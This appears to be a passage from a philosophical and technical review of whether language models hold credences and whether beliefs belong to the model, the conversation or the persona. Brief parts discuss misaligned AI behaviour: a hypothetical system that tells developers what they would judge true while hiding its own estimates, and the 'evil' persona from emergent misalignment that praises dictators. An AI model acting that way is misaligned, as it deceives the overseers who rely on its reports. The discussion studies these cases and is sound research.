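The most direct proposal uses the output probabilities themselves. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start with the question "Is it the case that *p*?", where *p* is any proposition. The probability of the word "yes" would be too low a measure, because the model might also agree by writing "indeed" or "sure". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, which gives the assent probability, as(*p*). The replies that disagree give ds(*p*) in the same way. Some replies do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the subject, so the credence is the share of agreement among the replies that take a side:

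cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

In the brain example, "Yes" and "No" are the only replies, so the credence is 0.575. If a fifth of the probability went to refusals and "Yes" and "No" split the rest in the same proportions, as(*p*) would be 0.46 and ds(*p*) would be 0.34, and the credence would still be 0.575.

The formula works for any proposition and any language model, and it uses only the model's own probabilities. But Keeling and Street reject it. They argue that if "yes" and "no" count because they express an attitude to the proposition, then "probably" and "perhaps" should count too, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out. They split "I am quite sure that *p*" into an assertion of *p* and a comment on the speaker's own state, and suggest counting only the assertion.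 This works less well for "probably", because removing the comment doesn't leave an assertion as strong as a plain "yes".

The result can also depend on how the question is worded. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) found that models of about 100 million parameters gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time. Those models were much smaller than current ones, but whenever two wordings give different results, the formula assigns two credences to one proposition.

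A model's answers may also reveal much less than its activations do. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered "YES" when asked whether each of 1,200 inferences was valid, although half were invalid. A probe on its activations classified 89.8% of the same inferences correctly. The probability of "YES" may still have varied from question to question.

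### Which models should be coherent?

Hofweber and colleagues' formula gives a number for every model, but they think it measures strength of belief only in some of them. A false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. The internal states of a base model do their job if they help predict text, so a false but simpler model of the world inside the network would be better than an accurate one if it predicted the text better. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs and are "arational", meaning that the rules of rationality don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

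On their account, truth can become part of the standard if developers reward truthful answers, connect the model to the world through something like a camera, or choose training text for its truth. They admit that rewarding truthful answers may tie the model only to what the people giving feedback believe.

A model that aims at truth should have coherent credences, for a reason that doesn't depend on betting. Suppose a model's credence is 0.74 in a claim and also 0.74 in its negation, as in the earlier example where each wording of a question suggested a different speaker. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the squared distances from the truth add up to 0.26² + 0.74² ≈ 0.62. Credences of 0.5 in each would give 0.50, which is closer to the truth whichever statement is true. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the rules of probability, some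 coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are.

The two numbers should fit together even if they came from separate conversations. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separate prompts give separate estimates of quantities that belong to a single probability space. If the estimates don't fit together, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the measurement method distorts them.

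### A forecast of the page

The two values of 0.74 aren't a mistake if they are forecasts of two different texts. On this reading, a base model has credences only about who is writing and what they will write next. In the brain example, it has a credence of 0.7 that a repeater is writing and 0.575 that the next word will be "Yes", and neither is a credence about brains.

This reading is closest to what pretraining rewards. It also fits Hofweber and colleagues' own test for belief better than they acknowledge, because a forecast of the next word can be right or wrong about the text, and training selects for forecasts that are right. They describe a related experiment in which researchers trained a model from scratch on text with a controlled amount of incoherence, and the model's probabilities appeared to track it. They count this as evidence that rational norms have some effect, but a model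 that only forecast text would produce the same result.

But a forecast of what the page will say isn't an answer to the question about brains. The forecast also stops making sense when the model writes the text itself, because there is then no actual writer, so the probabilities it assigns to possible authors can't be right or wrong.

A defender can accept both points and say that a base model only has credences about text. This claim is harder to believe when the text reports facts that the writer did not choose. The model's forecast of such text may contain a credence about the world, but it is hard to separate that credence from everything else in the forecast.

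### What a well-informed author would write

One way to separate them is to hold the author fixed. Let *e* be an expert who knows whether a claim is true and always says so. The expert answers "Yes" in every possible world where the claim is true and in no other, so

P("Yes" | *e*, *c*) = Σ_w P(*w* | *e*, *c*) P("Yes" | *e*, *w*, *c*) = P(claim | *e*, *c*).

Differences between authors no longer affect the result, and only uncertainty about the world remains. In the biography example, every plausible author knew the year of birth, so the probability of 0.25 for each year reflected only uncertainty about which year was correct. The method is attractive because it can get a credence about the world from a text predictor without looking inside it.

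Even if the expert is perfect, the fact that an expert is writing must not itself be evidence about the claim. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, but experts discuss 30% of false claims, to correct them, and only 10% of true ones. Given that an expert is discussing the claim, the probability that it is true is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, not 0.5.

Real experts also make mistakes. The nearest thing to an expert in the brain example is the careful writer, which gives a value of 0.05. Suppose careful writers answer "Yes" to 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and let *r* be the model's credence in the claim. Then

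P("Yes" | careful writer) = 0.95*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*).

A probability of 0.05 therefore means that *r* is 0. The model could be certain the claim is false, and the 0.05 would come entirely from the writers' mistakes. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them in this way, unless the experts would say the same thing whether or not the claim was true. Many geologists before the 1960s would have rejected continental drift in either case, so a forecast of their answers is almost no evidence about whether continents move.

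Asking for the truth in the prompt doesn't remove the mistakes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that some people told to "only make true statements" still lie or get things wrong. A model that imitates people would imitate these lies and mistakes too.

### When the expert knows more than the model

A different problem arises when a model is trained to predict an expert who has information the model lacks, and it appears only after the model has written something. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall, and so always makes a profit. The training data includes the trader's actions and profits but not the information behind them. If rises and falls are equally common, the model correctly gives "buy" and "sell"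 a probability of 0.5 each. It also correctly predicts a profit after either action, because the trader never loses.

When the model does the trading itself, it samples "buy" at random, which is no evidence about the price. It still predicts a profit with probability 1, when the right probability is 0.5. Douglas and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen in a chatbot. If it is unsure who wrote a research paper and happens to sample "Maxwell", it may then treat its own sentence as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeat the claim with more confidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) had already analysed such cases, which it calls self-delusions. In one of its examples, a model samples "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then treats this as information about the menu.

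So the expert's answer can measure the model's credence before the model acts, but not necessarily afterwards. Training on more of the expert's trades would not help, because the model already predicts the expert perfectly. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the results of its own actions removes the delusion. In the trading example, about half of the model's own purchases would lose money, and the retrained model would learn that "buy" no longer guarantees a profit. They argue that the usual post-training of assistants partly works this way.

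*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the more radical solution of converting training text into two kinds of statements, facts and records of claims, before the model learns from it. A web page that repeats the myth about brains would become a record that someone made the claim, with the source and date. Only results such as direct measurements, completed computations and proved theorems would enter the data as facts. A user could then ask for the probability that the claim is true, separately from the probability that anyone asserts it.

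This would give the predictor an explicit credence about brains. The credence could still be wrong, since Bengio and colleagues require only that it follow from the data and the starting assumptions. Their system is also still a proposal that specifies what the conversion must achieve but gives no complete method for it. The predictor would still have to work out from people's claims which factual statements are true.

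### What the Assistant reports

A trained chatbot already speaks as someone who is supposed to tell the truth, so its answer, or the probability it states, may be the best measure of its credence. The brain example describes a base model, so it doesn't determine what a chatbot would answer or what probability it would state. Post-training often rewards truthfulness, which satisfies Hofweber and colleagues' condition for belief, and a stated probability can express doubt in a single reply.

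Developers can reward only the answers they judge to be right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall, but not about sunshine, which nobody recorded. One possible system reports its own best estimates. Another gives whatever answers the developers would judge to be true. Both get full marks on the questions the developers can check, but they may give different answers about sunshine.

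Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback based only on behaviour can't guarantee the honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. They say the result also applies to predictors that are not agents, such as an earlier version of the design by Bengio and colleagues. The developers can look up the right answer about the brain myth, so both systems would give it. The difference matters for questions that people can't answer or answer wrongly, where an independent opinion from the model would be most valuable. However, the theorem doesn't show that training usually produces the dishonest system, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal states.

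Tests of stated probabilities give more practical reasons for caution. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. When it stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. As they raised the temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of responses giving its most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while its average stated confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy near 37%. Stated confidence and answer consistency therefore can't both measure the model's credence at every temperature.

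Keeling and Street would object to the second measure because it depends on the temperature, which the user chooses. They also object to using a single stated probability, because the model samples it from several it could have given. Averaging many reports would reduce the randomness, but we would still need a reason to think the average matches a credence.

### A variable inside the network

Reports and answers could all be imperfect signs of the network's internal representation of how likely a claim is to be true. In the brain example, the model could represent the myth as almost certainly false while giving "Yes" a probability of 0.575. Truth probes offer some support for this possibility, since they still mostly separated true claims from false ones when a model was playing a character who believed the false ones.

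Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that the inside of the network is the natural place to look. The usual way to measure a person's credence is to offer a bet or pay for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not want it. Researchers do, however, have complete access to its activations and can change them. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for a belief-like representation, each of which it can pass to a greater or lesser degree:

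- It should be accurate.
- Its values for related claims should be coherent.
- It should work in the same way across different subjects.
- The model should use it to decide what to write.

They also answer the objection that a model has no beliefs because it only predicts text. People who make this objection infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution favoured people for leaving more descendants, not for believing the truth, but people still keep track of the truth in many areas because it helps. This reply also challenges Hofweber and colleagues' argument about base models. If an accurate representation can't be a belief because it was only a means to another end, human beliefs may fail the same test.

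Sarfati and colleagues show how much an internal measure can add. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its forecast would be right. They then sorted the forecasts by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Gap for stated confidence | Gap for the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
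| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The probe's estimate also changed with the evidence. When the researchers removed a news article from the prompt or added a misleading one, the estimate and the stated forecast moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. When removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, the estimate and the forecast still agreed 78.5% of the time.

The calibration comparison is biased towards the probes, however, because they learned from thousands of known results how to turn activations into probabilities, while the stated figures had no such correction. When the researchers corrected the stated confidence of a model trained to be well calibrated, its gap on mathematics problems was 0.125, slightly smaller than the probe's 0.143. A well-calibrated probe may therefore forecast well from the model's activations without having found a number that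 the model itself uses.

Keeling and Street argue that a probe could predict which claims are true even if it detected an attitude other than belief, such as a desire, that happened to correlate with truth. They add that a model might represent claims as true or false without representing any degree of confidence.

A graded measure of belief may still not capture how stable the belief is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to measure how well a model's assessment of a claim survives when other statements come before it. A probe's probability for a claim predicted part of this stability, but claims with similar probabilities still differed in stability, and they differed in similar ways across models. On the usual view, credence doesn't measure how hard a belief is to give up, so this isn't a serious problem. It would be if credence did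 measure that, as Hofweber and colleagues suggest. The usual view allows two people to have the same credence with different stability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both have a credence of 0.5 in heads, but ten heads in a row should change the second person's credence much more.

### One number behind many answers

Another approach treats the model's credence as the single number that best predicts its behaviour, even if researchers can't find that number in the activations. Philosophers have long taken this approach. Hase and colleagues quote Daniel Dennett's argument that we might as well say a raccoon has beliefs, because we predict its behaviour with the same reasoning whatever we call its internal states.

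Smolin and Wilder tested this idea in September 2026. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, 16 prompts asked for three probability judgments and 13 decisions. Many of the decisions were equivalent. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least a third, told that missing a case was twice as bad as an unnecessary test, or offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. Someone who cares only about the average result should say yes to all three when their credence is above a third.

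Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies around *z*, and each decision *j* depends on it through

log odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log odds of *z*.

The number β_j is positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. They fitted these relationships on some cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the probability judgments alone and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability judgments.

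The scores of 0.8 to 0.95 for highly capable models measure concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Allowing a second hidden number, or a more flexible relationship between *z* and the decisions, did not detectably improve the results. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of a *z* inferred from all the other outputs. In these models, the Assistant's report therefore nearly coincides with the hidden number and can serve as a simple measure of it.

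Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when the prompt stated a threshold. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

These results are the best behavioural evidence that models have something like credences. They are also hard to explain as forecasts of what people usually write, because a question about a particular patient is unlikely to have a popular answer online. The question about the brain myth does have a popular answer, so a single number that predicted a model's answers to it might measure the myth's popularity. That example contains only one question, so it doesn't determine a value for *z*.

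Smolin and Wilder's prompts vary the question, the threshold, the stakes and the costs, but never the persona that answers. The hidden number *z* could therefore be the belief of one default speaker, and the test can't show that it would predict the model's answers in another role. It might not, since models in experiments by Xu and colleagues stated more confidence as experts than as laymen without being more accurate. Researchers could check by inferring *z* from the Assistant's answers and using it to predict the model's decisions when it plays someone else.

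The approach also sets a low bar for belief, because predictable behaviour might have some other cause. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They reply that the description is useful because it predicts responses to new kinds of questions and in new domains.

### No credence at all

The sceptic holds that none of these numbers is a credence. Keeling and Street don't go that far, but the three claims in their paper show what anyone who disagrees with the sceptic would have to establish.

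Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean it literally when they say a model is 75% confident. If researchers meant only the probability of a token, they would call models confident only about which token comes next. Many also say they want honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. This distinction makes sense only if the model has some confidence to report.

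Their metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a model that finds its way around a simulated building through text commands may have degrees of confidence about the layout, or it may instead be relying on statistical patterns in language.

Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that the usual measurements may not track credences even if models have them. These measurements include output probabilities, stated confidence, and counts of the answers a model gives when asked the same question many times. A user can make the answers almost perfectly consistent by restricting sampling to the most likely tokens. Sampling from the full distribution at the training temperature avoids that distortion, but Keeling and Street still see no established mechanism that would make the spread of answers match the model's confidence.

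Keeling and Street wrote in 2024, and Smolin and Wilder's results have since made it harder to dismiss every measurement. But for Keeling and Street, a credence is a state that helps cause behaviour, and a number inferred from behaviour might not cause anything. Researchers who use probes can change a model's answers by altering its activations, but this doesn't show that the altered quantity is a degree of confidence. The sceptic's position would be much weaker if researchers found a variable in the activations that matched *z* from case to case, and if raising it changed the stated probability, the bets and the other decisions by as much as a higher credence should.

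### The seven readings compared

Here *p* is the claim about brains.

| Reading | Formula or test | Value in the example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assent probability | as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)) | 0.575 | It changes with the apparent author when the evidence about *p* does not |
| Credence about text | Probability of each author and of the next token | 0.7 for a repeater, 0.575 for "Yes" | Clues about the author don't change the forecasts as they should |
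| Well-informed author | Probability of "Yes" given such an author | 0.05 for a careful writer | The model represents *p* as false but predicts that the author will assert it |
| Assistant's report | Its answer or stated probability | Not fixed | It follows the evaluators' opinion when the model's other behaviour does not |
| Internal variable | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use | Not fixed, possibly near 0 | Changing the variable has no effect on answers or decisions |
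| Hidden degree of belief | One number predicts responses to many prompts | Not fixed | The same case needs different numbers for different prompts |
| None | No quantity does the work of a credence | No value | An internal variable responds to evidence and guides both reports and decisions |

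## Would that credence belong to the model, the conversation or the character?

One set of weights can run many conversations at once. Suppose two users paste the page about brains into the same base model. The first leaves out the formal opening, so the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.575. The second includes it, and the probability of "Yes" is 0.20. If each run outputs its more likely answer, the same weights produce "Yes" for the first user and "No" for the second at the same time. If a third user pastes the page without the opening and adds it a minute later, the probability falls from 0.575 to 0.20 within a single conversation.

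A person who held both opinions at once would be incoherent, but one who held them a minute apart might have changed their mind. Whether either description fits the model depends on how many believers there are. The two numbers are more plausibly forecasts of the text on a page than opinions about brains, but better measures of credence would raise the same problem, because the network computes its activations separately for each conversation.

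In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe a case in which one user credibly tells a chatbot about an event that happened after its training ended, and another user credibly tells the same chatbot something incompatible. If a single believer takes part in both conversations, it may believe a claim and its negation.

### One believer per conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), treats who holds a belief and whether the belief is real as separate questions. A system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really believes anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has actual beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

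Chalmers rejects the model as the holder because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently from one context to another. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, since a company may send successive messages in one conversation to different data centres, and a single chip may serve many users. The virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever the hardware, is a better candidate. But a company can also switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers chooses the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

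On this view, the first two users are dealing with two holders of a credence, who disagree as two people might. The third user is dealing with one holder whose credence changed, even if the company replaced the model after the first number.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar count in a 2025 paper, but they think the beliefs are real. They defend interpretationism, which Smolin and Wilder also discuss. On this theory, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. He adds that each conversation is roughly its own agent, and that it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs for the whole model.

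An interpretationist could still deny that the base model's runs have any credence about brains. A single word at the end of a page is very little behaviour to explain, and we can explain it well as a forecast of how the page continues.

Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence for treating conversations separately. They let a model reason for a while, split the run into branches and measured the beliefs in each. They found that beliefs shift enough during reasoning for an instance's beliefs to differ from those of the model it started from.

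### What lasts from one word to the next?

Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that no single conversational partner is present throughout a chat with a language model. Successive replies may come from data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, and Birch holds that little more than the transcript connects them. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at each appointment, all of whom have read the notes. He allows that a model might have a momentary mental state while it computes a single token. On this view, the credence of 0.575 could belong at most to one moment of processing, and its fall to 0.20 would not be a change of mind.

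Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model passes much more than the transcript from one step to the next. As it processes each token, its attention heads store lists of numbers that later steps use. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 of these lists (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier tokens), each containing 128 numbers.

Some of the links carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its activations represented "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the line. The links carried that representation forward, and the line ended with "rabbit".

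If a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually processes the transcript again and rebuilds almost identical stored numbers. A different model would compute different numbers and might settle on another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread. In their view, the third user is dealing with one holder whose credence changed, or with two holders if the company switched models in between.

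These links are large enough to show that a lot of information passes between steps. But the transcript and the weights together determine that information almost completely, so another server can rebuild it. Birch could accept this and still say that a mind rebuilt from a record is a new mind. The rhyme shows that the transcript alone doesn't determine the plan, because a different model could read the same words and continue with a different one.

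### When the character changes halfway

Some conversations push a model into a different character. Chalmers reports receiving emails from people who believe they have found a conscious being in a chatbot, and he calls the character they describe Aura. Lu and colleagues brought out a similar character by repeatedly asking a model about its own experience.

Beckmann and Butlin propose two views on which such a change matters. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a new mind replaces the Assistant when Aura appears. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in the model that produces a persona, and the same Aura is present in every conversation that activates it. They use "persona" more narrowly than most researchers, to mean a stable character that the model tends to return to. This includes the Assistant and the "evil"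 character of emergent misalignment, but not Darwin, which they regard as a shallow role that a deeper persona can play.

Beckmann and Butlin's main evidence comes from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that change its behaviour on almost every subject, as the "toxic persona" feature does. Fine-tuning on insecure code teaches a model nothing about dictators, so they infer that the weights already contained answers praising dictators and that the persona vector gave access to those answers. Adding the vector has the most effect in a narrow band of middle layers and almost none in late ones, as we would expect if the network selects a persona before working out an answer. These results support both persona views because they tie a persona to an identifiable mechanism.

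Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona lasts through a conversation. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura and, without changing the text, moved only the stored numbers for the chatbot's earlier turns about 15% along the Assistant Axis. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The original model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". The persona therefore depends partly on traces of the model's earlier activity, which fits a mind that exists within one conversation.

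Another of their experiments poses a problem for the instance-persona view. While the model was processing the user's messages, its position on the axis seemed to reflect the user and hardly depended on which persona had been replying. Either the persona's mind stops whenever the user speaks, or it continues only in the sense that the model is disposed to return to it. Both experiments are preliminary and used a single model.

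The model-persona view needs distinct personas as well as lasting traces, because if personas blend smoothly into one another, there is no principled way to say that two conversations contain the same one. As evidence that personas occupy separate regions, Beckmann and Butlin cite findings that fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on extreme sports shifts models in very similar directions, and that a model is hard to steer back once a conversation has made it "evil". These findings show that models tend to end up in certain regions and stay there, but not that the regions have sharp boundaries.

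How the persona views apply to the two numbers depends on who is speaking. In the original example, both numbers are averages over careful writers and repeaters, whose own probabilities of "Yes" stay the same. If each type of writer were a persona with its own credence, nobody would hold either average, and only the weights on the two types would have changed. If the Assistant reported the two numbers as its own credences in separate conversations, there would be two holders on the instance-persona view, but one holder with conflicting credences on the model-persona view. On both views, the third user's Assistant would have changed its mind.

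Beckmann and Butlin argue that such conflicts are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases. The comparison is imperfect, because a person's later belief usually replaces the earlier one, whereas the two conversations may never affect each other. The model-persona view does fit how a user might react after losing an account and getting the same model to produce Aura again, since it would be natural to say that the old Aura was back. If training ever removed every persona but the Assistant, each model would have exactly one mind on this view.

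### Is the character only in the user's head?

Birch also argues that users project the character onto the conversation, much as people see intentions in moving triangles. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) respond by contrasting chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man called Chuck names and befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him and each separately predicted what Wilson would do, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could correct them. But two people who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and see who was right.

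This is a good reply to the claim that the user invents the character. Keeling and Street use Dennett's idea of a real pattern to argue that a predictable character can have a mind. A pattern is real if describing it is more efficient than listing every physical detail, and on this view a system has beliefs if attributing them gives efficient and accurate predictions. They offer this theory as plausible and do not try to prove it.

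Not every character counts as a mind under the theory. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen. The other players can predict what the Queen will do from her hatred of bards, but they can predict it just as well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her beliefs about the Queen. Roberta's psychology also explains what happens when she steps out of character, so there is no need to count the Queen as a second mind. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no such player behind it, because the underlying network has no unified psychology of its own.

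Darwin is a problem for this argument. Sturgeon and colleagues' fine-tuned Darwin readily gives up mistaken claims when challenged, which looks a lot like Roberta showing through the Queen. By the same reasoning, Darwin would not be a separate believer. The player could still be the Assistant rather than the whole network, which would leave Keeling and Street with at least one character that has a mind.

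They locate the character in the exchange between user and model, so it can survive a change of server or even of model. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn. A character can also change gradually and remain the same character, but a sudden jailbreak may replace it with another. An Assistant that lowered its credence from 0.575 to 0.20 after reading the formal opening would be one character that changed its mind, and Assistants in two conversations would be two characters. On this view, the base model's original numbers probably belong to no one, because a character that is only latent in a network is only a potential mind, and completing a page involves no exchange with a user.

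### Claims inside a game of make-believe

Shanahan and colleagues' account of chatbots as role-players suggests that a chatbot's beliefs belong to a fiction. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) applies this idea to what chatbots write. Most theories of meaning require speakers to have intentions, follow conventions or stand in the right causal relation to the things they mention. Mallory accepts that chatbots don't meet these requirements and that their sentences are therefore literally meaningless, but argues that users treat the sentences as meaningful in a game of make-believe.

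Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a therapist, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum called such reactions delusional, but Mallory thinks she could have been imagining a therapist without believing there was one.

People can learn facts from such a game. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is, although Italy is not a boot. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "I am 20% sure" may give a useful estimate, as a measuring instrument does. If it had written "57.5%" earlier in the same conversation, a character would have changed its mind within the game. If the two figures came from separate conversations, they would belong to two characters. In reality, nobody would hold either credence.

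Mallory's argument is about speech, not what goes on inside a network. A parrot's brain can represent things even if the words it repeats mean nothing, and Mallory allows the same for neural networks. Fictionalism is therefore compatible with a successful truth probe and with a credence in the activations. Mallory also limits the claim to the chatbots of the time.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explore the less drastic possibility that even a model's new sentences inherit their meaning from the human text they are based on. The sentences would then have meaning even if the model didn't believe them, just as a photocopy has meaning without the photocopier having beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald think cases where a model seems to refer to something new are a problem for this idea.

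### Which disagreements are about the word "belief"?

Goldstein and Chalmers could agree on every prediction about a conversation and still disagree about whether to drop the "quasi-", because they differ on whether predictable behaviour is enough for belief. No further experiment on the model would settle that question.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, a personal agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. After repeated automated status checks, the agent stopped answering as Paul and began referring to Paul as someone else. In later tests, some agents lost the anchor that had kept them in their assigned persona. After ordinary conversation had resumed, only 1 of these 18 agents still spoke as the persona, compared with all 17 that had kept the anchor. Information about the persona could remain in the conversation even when the agent no longer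 referred to the persona as "I".

All the results are compatible with both views. Defenders of the virtual instance can say that one mind stopped calling itself Paul, while defenders of the instance-persona view can say that Paul's mind ended. Beckmann and Butlin compare such cases to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. People usually count him as the same man. A chatbot's new persona also has access to everything stored under the old one, so defenders of the instance-persona view have to accept that a mind can begin with somebody else's memories.

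Part of Shanahan's disagreement with the others is also about words. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan's defence of an earlier paper, accepts that it is natural to speak loosely of a chatbot's beliefs. But a simple chatbot can't look to see whether there is water in a pot, so Shanahan urges care with the word "belief", though less care is needed as developers add cameras and robot bodies. The paper says this was never meant as a metaphysical position.

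Other disagreements do depend on evidence. Researchers could move a model's activations in small steps from the Assistant to Aura and check whether its answers to many unrelated questions change together at some point or one by one. A sudden joint change would be evidence for the separate regions that the model-persona view requires, and a gradual change would be evidence against them.

For an interpretationist, the choice of holder also depends partly on evidence, because the best holder is the one whose beliefs predict the most behaviour. The best holder may differ from claim to claim. A model's information about brains, for example, is in its weights, so one credence for the whole model might predict the Assistant's answers in nearly every conversation. News that a user supplies is only in that conversation, so predicting answers about it requires a separate credence for that conversation.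 Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman reject the model as a holder because its behaviour varies so much between contexts, but they would have less reason to do so for claims on which its behaviour hardly varies.
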